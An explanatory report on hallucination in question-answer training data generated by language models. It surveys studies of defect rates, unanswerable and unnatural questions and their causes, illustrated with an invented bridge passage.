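# Hallucination in question-answer training data written by black-box language models

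## What is model-written question-answer data, and why is it hard to trust?

Model-written question-answer data is training material that a language model produces from existing text. A developer gives the model a passage, asks for questions and answers about it, and trains a model (sometimes the same one) on the results. The practice is now common. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, call it a default way to teach language models, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes adding question-answer pairs from a search engine's answering system to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. This data is hard to trust because the model that writes it can make things up, and the made-up answers look like the rest.

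In this report, the *source passage* is the text that a question and its answer should come from. The *generator* is the language model that writes them, and a *pair* is one generated question with its generated answer.

### Why developers generate pairs

The plainest reason is money. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) gives a bill of $14.34 for 17,880 pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, less than a tenth of a cent each. Its estimate for having people write the same set is about $6,000, assuming one minute for an easy pair, three for a medium one, fifteen for a hard one, and a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day. That wage is very low, so the real gap is probably wider. (These pairs did not come from documents. They served to train a router, a program that picks which model should handle a request. Writing from documents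 costs somewhat more, because the generator has to read each passage as well.)

A hospital or bank may have plenty of text but no questions about it, and may not be allowed to show the text to outside annotators even if it can pay them. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*, a Microsoft blog post (AliciaFrame, 2025), names healthcare and finance as fields where training data is scarce, sensitive or out of reach for compliance reasons, and presents a Microsoft tool that turns an uploaded file into question-answer pairs. Red Hat's software manual *Generate synthetic data* adds that a pretrained model typically encounters most facts only once or twice in training, so its knowledge of a company's own affairs is patchy or absent.

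Training on question-answer pairs seems to improve recall more than training on the documents directly. Alimaskina and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained on plain text often stored a fact but could not retrieve it. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) applied this idea at the scale of pretraining. They turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs, about three per document. Models trained only on these pairs did better on benchmarks of free-form answers than models trained on an equal amount of text from the original documents.

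### From document to training set

To create this data, researchers split documents into passages, prompt the generator with each passage, and collect the resulting question-answer pairs for training. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), each prompt requests four pairs with short factual answers. The generator returns them in JSON, a structured text format, with separate fields for the question and answer. A program removes any surplus pairs and repeats failed requests. The generator is the same model that later learns from the pairs, Qwen3-4B in some runs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in others.

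This kind of parsing checks only the format, so it rejects output the program cannot read but accepts a false answer that is formatted correctly. By default, the recipe also drops the passage before training, so the model learns from the question and answer alone, with nothing to check the answer against.

Developers differ in whether they start with the question or the answer. *Docs2Synth* (2026), which deals with scanned documents in private collections, first picks an item from the document and then prompts the generator for a question that the item answers. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question. A model wrote each of its 2.8 million questions from a web document and was then asked whether a correct answer could be derived from that document. About 82% of the questions got a reference answer this way. In Red Hat's example, a model first summarizes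 each document, and the question-answer pairs come from the summaries instead of the original text.

Model-written question-answer data reads somewhat differently from human-written data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) showed a model a few human-written examples and had it write new questions for the source texts of four question-answering datasets. The generated questions and answers were longer than the human ones and followed the wording of the text more closely.

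### From Self-Instruct to grounded generation

The method grew out of one that used no documents. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight task descriptions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new tasks. Simple filters removed near-duplicates, items that were too long or too short, and tasks mentioning things like images that a text model cannot handle. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples and cost about $600.

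One of the team then checked 200 of these by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct in only 58%, and all parts of the example were valid in 54%. The filters compared wording and length, so they could hardly have caught the wrong outputs. Training on the set nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (the score measures word overlap with a reference answer). This seems to be mostly because the original GPT-3 barely followed instructions. A model can learn to follow instructions from a wrong answer in the right format, but it can't learn facts such as dates or dosages that way.

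A model that writes questions and answers without a source text can draw only on its own memory, so the next step was to give it a text. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took web documents written by people and had a model write the instruction that each document would answer. In *Source2Synth*, Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues (2024) built questions from Wikipedia articles and tables. In one of their examples, the generator starts with the article on the Moon and the entity "Apollo 11" and writes a question asking which spaceflight first landed humans there. It then uses a second article to write a question asking who commanded Apollo 11, and merges the two into one question that needs both articles. In *Autodata*, which has an agent revise its questions over several rounds, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) write that such grounding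 is meant to reduce hallucination and increase diversity.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains why grounding should help. When a model trains on questions and answers it invented, factual errors in both compound because nothing outside the loop corrects them. In the *SPICE* system, one model writes questions with a document in view and then answers them without it. The paper says that grounding "prevents hallucination", but its evidence is that the trained models score better on reasoning benchmarks, by 9.1 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model tested. That shows the questions are useful, not that they are free of errors. A generator with the right information in its prompt can still add to it. Alimaskina and colleagues measured the errors more directly. Across two generators and three document collections, between 0.6% and 13.3% of the generated items had no reliable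 support in their passage, though these figures are approximate because a language model did the checking.

### An invented example

The following passage is invented, bridge and all.

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. It was designed by Ines Kolb and replaced a ferry that had run since 1874. Its main span was strengthened in 1968.

Suppose a generator reads it and returns six questions:

- (a) When did the bridge open?
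- (b) Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?
- (c) How long had the ferry been running when the span was strengthened?
- (d) According to the passage, what happened in 1968?
- (e) Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?
- (f) How many years did the ferry run before the bridge opened?

Of questions (a) to (f), only (a) and (f) are sound. The question-answer pair built on (f) is still defective, because the generated answer is 47 and the correct answer is 57.

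### Hallucination, and the vocabulary of checking

*Hallucination* means generated content that the source passage does not support (a *faithfulness error*) or that is false (a *factuality error*). An answer can have one error without the other, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*. If the passage contained a misprint and the bridge really opened in 1932, the answer "1931" would be faithful but false. If the generator correctly added that Kolb was born in Graz, but the passage did not support this, the addition would be factual but unfaithful. Belikova and Rykov also tie factuality to a date, because facts about the world can change while the passage stays the same. Other writers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, roughly those that conflict with the given text and those that conflict with outside knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large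 Language Models* (2025) notes that the published schemes overlap and that the field has not settled on one.

People who use the trained model care whether its answers are true, but a developer who has only the source passage can only check whether the answers in the training data are faithful to it. Faithful answers are usually true if the passage is good, but may be false if it is careless or outdated.

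A question can be flawed even if it doesn't assert anything. A question is *answerable* if the source passage provides a definite answer. A *false premise* is an assumption in a question that is untrue or absent from the source passage.

A *verifier* is any model or program that decides whether to keep a pair, and a *judge* is a verifier made by prompting a language model to grade the pair. A *self-consistency check* samples a model several times on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. If three attempts at question (f) give 47, 57 and 56, the check flags a possible hallucination. If all three give 47, the check misses a *self-consistent error*, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. A *round-trip check* answers the generated question again from the source passage and compares the new answer with the generated one.

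Some checks rely on *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ines Kolb designed the bridge" entails "the bridge had a designer", but it does not entail "Kolb was an engineer".

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, compares detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a developer still has to choose the score at which to discard a pair. After filtering, the number that matters is the *residual error rate*, the share of defective pairs among those that pass all checks. If 1,000 pairs pass and 30 are defective, the rate is 3%.

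### What a developer can see of the generator

How a developer can look for hallucinations depends on how much of the model they can access. With a *black-box* model, they see only the text it writes. With a *grey-box* model, they also see token probabilities, the numbers the model assigned to the words or word fragments it might have written next. With a *white-box* model, they can inspect its internal states, the intermediate values it computes on the way to each word. Access also depends on how the model is run, so the same open-weight model is white-box on a developer's own machine and black-box behind a service that returns only text.

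Sources disagree about how often commercial services provide token probabilities. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes them as commonly available, while *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) finds that many services provide them only intermittently. Black-box methods work with any model that returns text, so they don't need these probabilities.

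### The trust problem

These problems matter largely because developers can't read everything they train on. Reading the 2.8 million questions in NaturalReasoning at one minute each would take one person about 23 years of full-time work. Microsoft's *Prepare training data for fine-tuning* advises developers to check synthetic examples for incorrect information, starting with 50 to 100 and then scaling up. A sample of that size will expose a generator that fails badly, but it can easily miss rare errors. If 1% of the pairs are defective, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing none of them. In a dataset of a billion pairs, the same 1% would be ten million defective pairs.

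Skimming won't catch these defects, because they don't show in the prose. Question (e) reads as smoothly as question (a), and 47 looks as good as 57 until someone does the subtraction. Developers also don't usually measure the data itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, found that most evaluations score the model trained on the data, and that direct assessment of the data is comparatively underdeveloped. A benchmark score can show that training helped overall, but it doesn't identify individual bad pairs, such as the one about the ferry.

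Black-box access also hides the probabilities behind an answer. With token probabilities, a developer might see that 47 was only slightly more likely than 57, but a black-box generator returns only the answer. The developer can prompt the generator for a confidence estimate, but that estimate is also generated text. In the OpenHalDet tests, Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of such self-reports as a warning varied strongly from one setting to another. Fuller access to the generator raised the best scores that detectors reached in the same tests, but it did not make them reliably better. Without that access, the developer can only ask the question again and compare the answers, or check the answer against the source passage.

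## What can be wrong with a generated question, and how often does it happen?

A generated question can be badly worded, or it can fail to match the source passage or its paired answer. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts these failures into ten types. The table gives an invented example of each, based on the Harrow Bridge passage.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
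| Incomplete | An essential part is missing | "When did the Harrow" |
| Not a question | The text is a statement | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Spelling error | A misspelling makes the question harder to read | "Who desinged the bridge?" |
| Grammar error | Word order, tense or agreement is wrong | "When did the bridge opened?" |
| Vague | The question is too broad or has several readings | "What about the ferry?" |
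| Unnecessary copying | The question repeats a long stretch of the passage | "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry that had run since 1874, so who designed it?" |
| Off topic | The question has nothing to do with the passage | "What is the capital of Austria?" |
| Factual error | The question contradicts the passage | (e) "Who designed the bridge, which opened in 1968?" |
| Information not mentioned | The question asks for something the passage leaves out | (b) "Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?" |
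| Off-target answer | The question does not fit the answer supplied with it | "When did the bridge open?", with the answer "Ines Kolb" |

A question can have several of these errors at once, and questions with none get an eleventh label, "no error". Off-target counts as a question error here because the models received a passage and an answer and had to write a matching question. Many generators write the question first, and then a mismatch is usually an error in the answer, as with the wrong answer to question (f).

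Question (e) contains a clear factual error. Question (b) fits "information not mentioned", but that label covers two different faults. A question about the cost of the bridge would only ask for a fact missing from the passage. Question (b) asks for the reason for Kolb's choice, which the passage doesn't give, and also introduces a steel arch that the passage doesn't mention.

Question (c), "How long had the ferry been running when the span was strengthened?", is hard to classify. It presupposes that the ferry was still running in 1968, 37 years after the bridge replaced it, but it contains no false date, and both the ferry and the strengthening come from the passage. An annotator could call this a factual error, but no deletion would fix it, whereas (e) becomes a good question once its false clause is deleted. Question (c) also invites a plausible wrong answer of 94 years (1968 minus 1874).

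Question (d), "According to the passage, what happened in 1968?", would get the label "no error" because it is grammatical and the passage answers it. But nobody without the passage would ask it, and developers often drop the passage before training. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) give a real example from their data science courses. A model wrote a quiz question asking for the name of the data-processing engine mentioned in the "What is Spark?" section of the lecture notes. They faulted the question for giving away the answer, but it also refers to a section that someone without the notes can't see.

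### Illogical, unanswerable and unnatural questions

Complaints about generated questions often conflate three problems. An *illogical* question has premises that cannot all be true. An *unanswerable* question cannot be answered from the source passage. An *unnatural* question can be answered from the passage but isn't one a person would ask.

Each fault can occur without the others. "What did the bridge cost?" is unanswerable from the passage, but it is logical and a visitor might well ask it. Question (d) is unnatural, but logical and answerable. "Who designed the bridge that replaced, in 1931, a ferry first launched in 1940?" is only illogical, because a bridge can't replace a ferry that doesn't exist yet. The passage still names the designer, and a person with muddled notes could easily ask the question. Question (c) is both illogical and unanswerable, since no length of time would be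 correct.

A verifier that only checks whether the passage contains an answer will reject the question about cost, accept (d), and probably accept the question about the 1940 ferry. A filter for naturalness would keep the question about cost and drop (d).

Real questions are often unanswerable. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with real ones on topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. Nearly half of the real questions needed either live data or a refusal. Human ratings show that some generated questions are unanswerable too, although the same paper calls them "answerable by definition" because a model writes them from existing documents.

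### Fluent questions with no answer in the passage

In *QGEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings for 3,000 questions. They took 200 passages, each with a chosen answer, from SQuAD and HotpotQA, two widely used question-answering datasets. For each passage and answer, 14 model setups each wrote one question, and the original human question was the fifteenth. The models are now old, ranging from BART, with 140 million parameters, to GPT-4.

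Three postgraduate students scored every question from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions. Fluency, clarity and conciseness concern the wording. Relevance, consistency and answerability concern the passage, and answer consistency is whether the given answer fits the question. These are some of the average scores:

| Who wrote the questions | Fluency | Answerability | Fit to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
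| All 15 sources | 2.97 | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| People | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| GPT-4, without examples | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.72 |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 3.00 | 2.82 | 2.16 |

Averages this close to 3 can still include many failures. On answerability, a 1 means that the passage doesn't answer the question, and a 2 means that it answers only partly or by inference. With an average of 2.79, the share of ratings below 3 is between about 10%, if they were all 1s, and about 21%, if they were all 2s. The same calculation gives 2% to 3% for fluency and 21% to 41% for fit to the answer.

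GPT-3.5 without examples wrote the most fluent questions of the 15 sources, but they fit the answer in the prompt worst. They were about as answerable as the human questions, so most did have an answer in the passage, but often not the one in the prompt. GPT-4's questions fit much better and were slightly more answerable than the human questions, so the human questions weren't perfect either.

A generated question can be fluent but misrepresent its passage. One passage explains that the Mongols moved Han Chinese people to Central Asia, where they worked as artisans and farmers. A model wrote "Where did the Mongols work?", which scored the maximum 3 for fluency but 1.33 for answerability. Another passage says that Barack Obama stayed away from Kenya in 2013 because its president and deputy president faced trial at the International Criminal Court. The generated question asks why those two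 men did not visit the United States that year. It also scored 3 for fluency, but the model had mistaken Obama's reason for not visiting Kenya for a reason the two men did not visit the United States.

A question can also be rated answerable and still not match the answer supplied with it. "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" scored 3 on the first six dimensions and 1 on the last. The passage mentions a force of 500, but the supplied answer was 40, the size of a different company.

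Nearly every question in the set was fluent, so fluency barely helps to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Clarity and consistency with the passage were more closely related to answerability.

Before the main study, Fu and colleagues also checked 100 generated questions for specific errors and found some in 42. Of those 42, 20 did not match their answer, 13 were ambiguous, 8 asked for information beyond the passage and 3 were incorrectly phrased. For ErrEval, Fu and colleagues later labelled 300 QGEval questions by hand and found at least one error in about 46%.

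Off-target answers were again the most common error, at 29.0%, ahead of unnecessary copying at 8.3% and information not mentioned at 6.3%. These figures are probably shares of all labels, including "no error". The paper describes them as shares of all errors, but the other seven types are each rarer than 6.3% and could not together make up the remaining 56%.

### How generated questions differ from human ones

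ErrEval and QGEval have no category for unnaturalness, so the evidence on it comes from comparing model-written questions with human ones. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 each write 1,024 questions from the same 256 Wikipedia passages. They compared these questions with those in HotpotQA, which crowdworkers wrote from Wikipedia, and those in TriviaQA, which come from trivia enthusiasts.

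The largest difference was in the type of question. Requests for a description or explanation made up 27% to 45% of the models' questions and 3% or less of the human ones. Questions about who did or made something made up 34% and 40% of the two human sets, against 9% to 15% for the models. Rewording the prompt hardly changed this.

Average question length differed less. The human questions averaged 14 words in one dataset and 18 in the other, and three of the four models averaged between 15 and 18. For Llama, the paper gives both 23.6 and 18.5. The models' question lengths were more uniform, with standard deviations of about 4 to 6 words, compared with 6.5 and 10 for the human sets.

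The answers differed far more in length. Those in the human datasets average about two words, while model-written answers to the generated questions averaged 24 to 35. Zhang and colleagues then shortened the model-written answers as far as they could without lowering a model's rating of them, but the shortened answers still averaged 7 to 14 words. Length matters for hallucination because a two-word answer usually makes one claim, while a 30-word answer can make several, any of which may be wrong.

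The models also spread their questions across the whole passage, with slightly fewer about the beginning and end, whereas HotpotQA's writers concentrated on the beginning. Each question drew on a similar share of the passage, about 29% to 32% of the words for the models and 34% for HotpotQA.

Questions spread evenly across a document are useful to a developer who wants a model to learn all of it, but real users' questions are less evenly spread. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a search program that always returned the same five popular pages would have scored 0.545 on the real queries and 0.233 on the generated ones.

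HotpotQA and TriviaQA are also an odd standard for naturalness, because people wrote their questions for a dataset or a quiz. Search logs show what people type when they want to know something. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) uses 1,000 queries from the logs of a working Danish-language system. These queries averaged 7.0 words, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. Queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5 words, partly because they included chatty openings and instructions. When GPT-3.5 Turbo turned them into keywords, the average fell to 6.5 words, but only 0.2% were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real queries.

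Several of these comparisons come from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search step. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found generated questions more specific and technical than human ones in three of four datasets. The exception was SQuAD, where the human questions are also very specific. The people who wrote them could see the passage while writing, which suggests that some of the unnaturalness comes from seeing the text and would affect people too. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) names this problem and traces whether the concepts in a model-written query come from the searcher's side or from the answer.

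Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, warn that generated questions may be unrealistic as user queries, for example because they contain too many technical terms. Their example is a collection of research papers on coronaviruses, about which human experts had asked questions such as "What is RANBP2?" Given a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked in one sentence what the main routes of transmission were early in the Wuhan outbreak and which of them mattered more. When told to write as a clinical researcher would and to use fewer than ten words, it produced questions such as "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?"

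So prompting can remove much of the unnaturalness. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) reports a similar result for searches of scientific papers. Queries written entirely by a model were too specific and too formal. When the prompt included human queries as examples, raters who didn't know which queries were human mostly judged the model's queries and the human ones to be tied.

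In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), human raters gave model-synthesized questions 2.86 to 2.91 out of 3 for naturalness. Scores like these probably reflect how the questions are worded more than what they ask about. A rater can't tell from a single well-phrased question that real users would have typed two words or asked about a different page.

### Defect rates in recent work

Published checks since late 2025 give very different rates. In *DEEPAMBIGQA*, annotators compared answers with Wikipedia and Wikidata and found about 91% correct. *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, had people correct drafts written by models. Of these drafts, 15% to 20% had factual inaccuracies and 10% to 15% had ambiguous wording. About 20% to 25% of the open-ended answers left out relevant facts.

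*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark from November, is the most recent case. Models had already passed its 301 questions on every criterion, but human annotators found a defect in 49 of them (16.3%), most often poor readability. Revision under human guidance made 35 of the 49 usable. *KLEAR* discarded the other 14, including 8 that failed a criterion they had met before the revision.

The 16.3% in *KLEAR* is for questions that remained after filtering, while the *DisastQA* figures are for raw drafts. Rates for raw drafts also depend heavily on how strict the checkers are. An and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of their model-written multiple-choice questions did not meet their objectives, and they typically requested 15 to get 5 good ones. But they were choosing quiz questions for students, so they also rejected questions that were trivial or had wrong options that were too easy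 to rule out. Many of those questions would be harmless as training data.

The fault rate also depends on the task, even when the generator and checkers are the same. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) used the model Mixtral 8x22B to write questions that test whether an assistant uses software tools at the right times. For one set, Mixtral had to invent a question that a given tool could not answer. The researchers found faults in 9 of the 50 questions they inspected, and 4 of those 9 used "the" to refer to things that nobody had mentioned. For the other set, Mixtral rewrote an existing question to leave out one detail, which gave it less room to invent, and the researchers found no faults in the 50 they inspected.

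In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) prompted a model directly for difficult maths problems, with no source passage. They checked 100 by hand and found that 34 were ambiguous or vague, or had faulty reasoning or a wrong answer.

Changing the prompt alone can greatly change the rate of flawed questions. Filice and colleagues compared four ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write questions about Wikipedia articles, and had the same model grade the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain prompt scored 0.96 for answerability. Their own method, which specifies the kind of question and the kind of user, scored 0.86. Another method built around question types scored 0.79, and a tool that rewrites each question by a randomly chosen rule scored 0.56. The plain prompt also gave the least varied questions on most measures,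 so variety seems to have reduced answerability in these tests. The scores are average grades rather than shares of good questions, and they may be too high for all four methods, since model graders tend to overrate flawed questions.

A better generator helps, since GPT-4's questions fit their answers much better than GPT-3.5's, but some defects have other causes. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports that 51.3% of the items in one of its question sets had a content defect, such as an unsupported answer or an ill-formed question, according to an audit by a model that had not helped build the set. One cause was a late rewrite of the source text, which changed some facts after the questions had been written. A question that was originally faithful to the source could then be false, for example because it asked about a Tuesday that the source now called a Wednesday.

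Human checkers also disagree with each other. In QGEval, agreement among the three annotators' first-round scores was 0.35 for answerability and 0.18 for consistency with the passage, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.66 and 0.45 after the annotators reviewed and discussed their differences. A study with one annotator, or with no discussion, could therefore report quite a different error rate for the same questions.

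Human-written questions give a sense of how low the error rate can go. *ListQA* (2026) reports errors in 8 of 481 audited questions (1.7%), mostly from ambiguous framing. To reach that rate, the team used 44 writers, had a second person validate every pair, and discarded 10% of the material before a final review.

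## Why does a capable model write questions that its source cannot answer?

A modern model can easily read a short passage, and a generator usually has the source passage in its prompt. It may still write unanswerable questions for several reasons. The prompt may demand more questions than the passage supports, the model may mix in facts from its training, or splitting the document may cut off a name or date that a question needs. Writing a question to fit an answer may also be harder than answering one, and training may have rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. Experiments support the last two explanations, though most did not include a source passage. The evidence for the others is mainly examples.

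### Prompts that demand a fixed number

*Adaptive Chunking* (2026), a study of how to split documents for search, includes a typical generation prompt. The prompt requires "exactly" a set number of pairs per document, each with a different focus and each based only on the text. It includes no instruction for a document that has too little material for that many pairs.

The Harrow Bridge passage contains about five facts, so a generator could easily write five distinct question-answer pairs from it. To write twenty, it would have to repeat itself, ask about trivia or invent material, and the prompt forbids repeats. Question (b), "Why did Kolb choose a steel arch?", is the kind of invention one would expect.

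It is plausible that a fixed quota leads a model to write unsupported questions, but nobody seems to have tested this directly by running the same passages with different quotas and counting the unsupported questions. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a set in which the number of pairs varied by document. Across 8,000 documents, a judge found an average of more than 95% of the pairs fully supported. There was no fixed-quota version for comparison, so the flexible number may not explain the result. Alimaskina and colleagues found that requesting four diverse questions in one call reduced but did not eliminate generators' tendency to focus on the most prominent part of the text, so a model given a quota may repeat itself rather than invent material.

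### Facts from outside the passage

A model's output depends on both its prompt and what it learned in training, and the text doesn't show which of the two a fact came from. An instruction to use only the passage makes outside facts less likely but doesn't prevent them.

Generators do go beyond the passage. In *K2-V2*, the weak questions were often generic, such as "what is this used for", and their answers went beyond the facts on the page. The good questions asked for concrete details, such as a price or a warranty, that a single sentence could provide. An and colleagues found a quiz question about an attribute called "arr.rank", which appeared nowhere in their course materials. The name looks like a garbled memory of NumPy, a Python library whose attribute for the number of axes is "ndim", though its older documentation called that number the rank.

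It is harder to prove that such additions come from memory. If a generator correctly adds the birthplace of a bridge's designer, the fact almost certainly came from its training data. A wrong birthplace may be an incorrect version of something in that data or may be made up, and the text looks the same either way.

A model can also draw on memory when writing a pair without this being detectable. In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (2025), an earlier version of their comparison of model-written and human questions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had a model answer the generated questions without the Wikipedia passages. It answered about three quarters of them properly. A generator could therefore write many pairs about Wikipedia largely from memory, and the errors would show only where its memory and the passage differ. With a company's internal documents, a model has less relevant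 memory to draw on, but it also has less knowledge with which to correct a wrong guess.

Questions that stick to the passage tend to be less interesting. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), medium-sized models scored well on groundedness by reformatting what the passage said. Prompts that ask for more interesting questions probably lead models to use more outside knowledge, which would fit Filice and colleagues' finding that more varied questions were less answerable.

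### Names and dates lost when a document is split

Suppose a program splits the Harrow Bridge passage just before its last sentence. The second piece reads "Its main span was strengthened in 1968", without the bridge's name. A generator can write "When was its main span strengthened?", which makes no sense to a reader who doesn't have the piece, or it can supply a name that may be wrong. The *Adaptive Chunking* prompt requires self-contained questions and forbids outside knowledge, so no question about the span can satisfy both rules.

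Questions that make sense only with the source passage are well documented. Zhang and colleagues found that a plain prompt often produced such questions. They told the models to name everything directly and to avoid pronouns and phrases such as "according to the text". They also attached the section titles to each paragraph, which restores some of the context lost when a document is split.

But a generator can leave out context even when its prompt includes it. Lovin (2025), in *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write questions from sustainability reporting standards, which include a separate document for each of 68 industries. One question asked what share of "the company's Scope 1 emissions" (its direct greenhouse gas emissions) fell under emissions-limiting regulations. It didn't name the industry, so it could have referred to any of them.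 The prompt contained the whole document for that industry, so splitting didn't cause the omission. Splitting must cause some defects when it removes a name entirely, but these examples don't show how many.

### Writing a question for a given answer

The main experiment on question writing left out the source passage altogether. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, gave 16 language models an answer and had each write a question for it. The same models also answered ordinary questions, so the two skills could be compared. The 3,443 question-answer pairs came in four sets:

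| Type of answer | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 100 to 999 | 900 | 104 |
| Number with a word attached | 743 | 523 AD |
| Well-known person or thing | 900 | Vincent van Gogh |
| Obscure person or thing | 900 | *The Hunt in the Forest* |

The questions for the plain numbers were one-step sums. The rest came from a collection of trivia questions written by experts.

The prompt required the model to write a one-sentence question whose only possible answer was the one given. The model could not put the answer in the question, and it could write "IDK" (I don't know) if no such question existed. A judge based on GPT-4o then decided whether each question had that answer. The judge agreed with human annotators 90% of the time, and 1,280 human-labelled questions showed the same pattern as the full results.

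The models were much worse at writing questions than at answering them when the answer was a number. For Llama 3 and Command R, the difference in accuracy on plain numbers was more than 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Question writing was slightly more accurate in 31 of 32 comparisons where the answer was a person or thing. So writing questions is much harder than answering them for some kinds of answer, but not in general.

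Balepur and colleagues then gave each model its own questions to answer. In their main example, they asked GPT-4 to write a question with the answer 488, and it wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" When it later received that question, it correctly answered 77 (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19). No question of this form has the answer 488, since the first 17 primes add up to 440 and the first 18 to 501, but a simpler question such as "What is 400 plus 88?" does.

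Missing knowledge can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4 could do the sum that exposed its own mistake. Claude 3 Opus made a similar error. Given the answer "127 countries", it asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, then correctly answered 188. Opus answered its own invalid questions correctly in 33% of cases. In other cases a model failed to answer the invalid question it had written, so some questions were too hard for the model that wrote them.

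*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) applies the same reasoning to facts requested alone and within a longer answer. If a model gets a fact right in one format but wrong in the other, it has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it consistently.

The difference likely arises because an ordinary question has one answer, while an answer could belong to many questions. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains that a model checking a response has to evaluate only that response, but a model generating one has to divide its probability among all the valid responses and their possible wordings. Most of the obvious questions with the answer "Vincent van Gogh" are good ones. Few well-known facts involve the number 488, so the model has to construct a question that happens to have that answer.

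The models often seem to have reused familiar questions. Llama 3 70B produced 379 duplicate questions for answers that were plain numbers, even though the answers differed. Claude 3 Haiku asked "How many days are there in a year?" for the answer 800.

Many of the failed questions were also needlessly complicated. Balepur and colleagues read failed and successful questions from three strong models on the plain-number set. The failed questions often needed several steps, such as adding up primes or the legs of a human, a cat and a spider, while the successful ones usually needed a single step, such as squaring 19, or asked for a well-known fact. They attribute this to training on human preferences, because people tend to favour complex output even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this explanation.

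Models can write questions with false premises even when there is no passage to misread. Balepur and colleagues read 30 questions per model for which the requested answer was a number with a word attached. Between 30% and 60% of the failed questions were unanswerable, with GPT-4 near the top of that range. The rest were clear but had a different answer from the one requested. Most of the unanswerable questions lacked necessary information or had a false premise. GPT-4 asked how many people attended "the annual community festival last year" without saying where. Opus asked how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022, but Jonathan was still alive.

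Better prompting helped only a little. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on numbers by about 0.15, but it still wrote questions much less accurately than it answered them. Neither telling it to check its own question nor showing it five good examples eliminated the difference.

These results come from models from 2024 or earlier, and the study does not seem to have been repeated on newer ones. GPT-4o, one of the newest models tested, was an exception and was already mostly consistent on numbers. Current models that reason before answering can also work through a sum before settling on a question, so failures on plain numbers are probably much rarer now.

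The models also had no source passage. A generator that has one can build its question from the sentence that contains the answer, without having to recall a suitable fact. But mismatched questions were still the most common error in QGEval, where the models had both a passage and an answer.

### Answer first or question first

Balepur and colleagues recommend that people write the question and let the model answer it when the answer is a number, but supply the answer and let the model write the question when the answer is text. The same choice of whether to start with the question or the answer arises when a model writes both from a passage.

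If a generator starts with the answer, it can copy that answer from the passage, but the question it writes may fit a different answer or have several correct ones. Given "1968" from the Harrow Bridge passage, a generator might ask "When did work on the bridge take place?", but 1931 could also be correct. Copying answers also rules out good questions such as (f), "How many years did the ferry run before the bridge opened?", because the answer, 57, doesn't appear in the passage.

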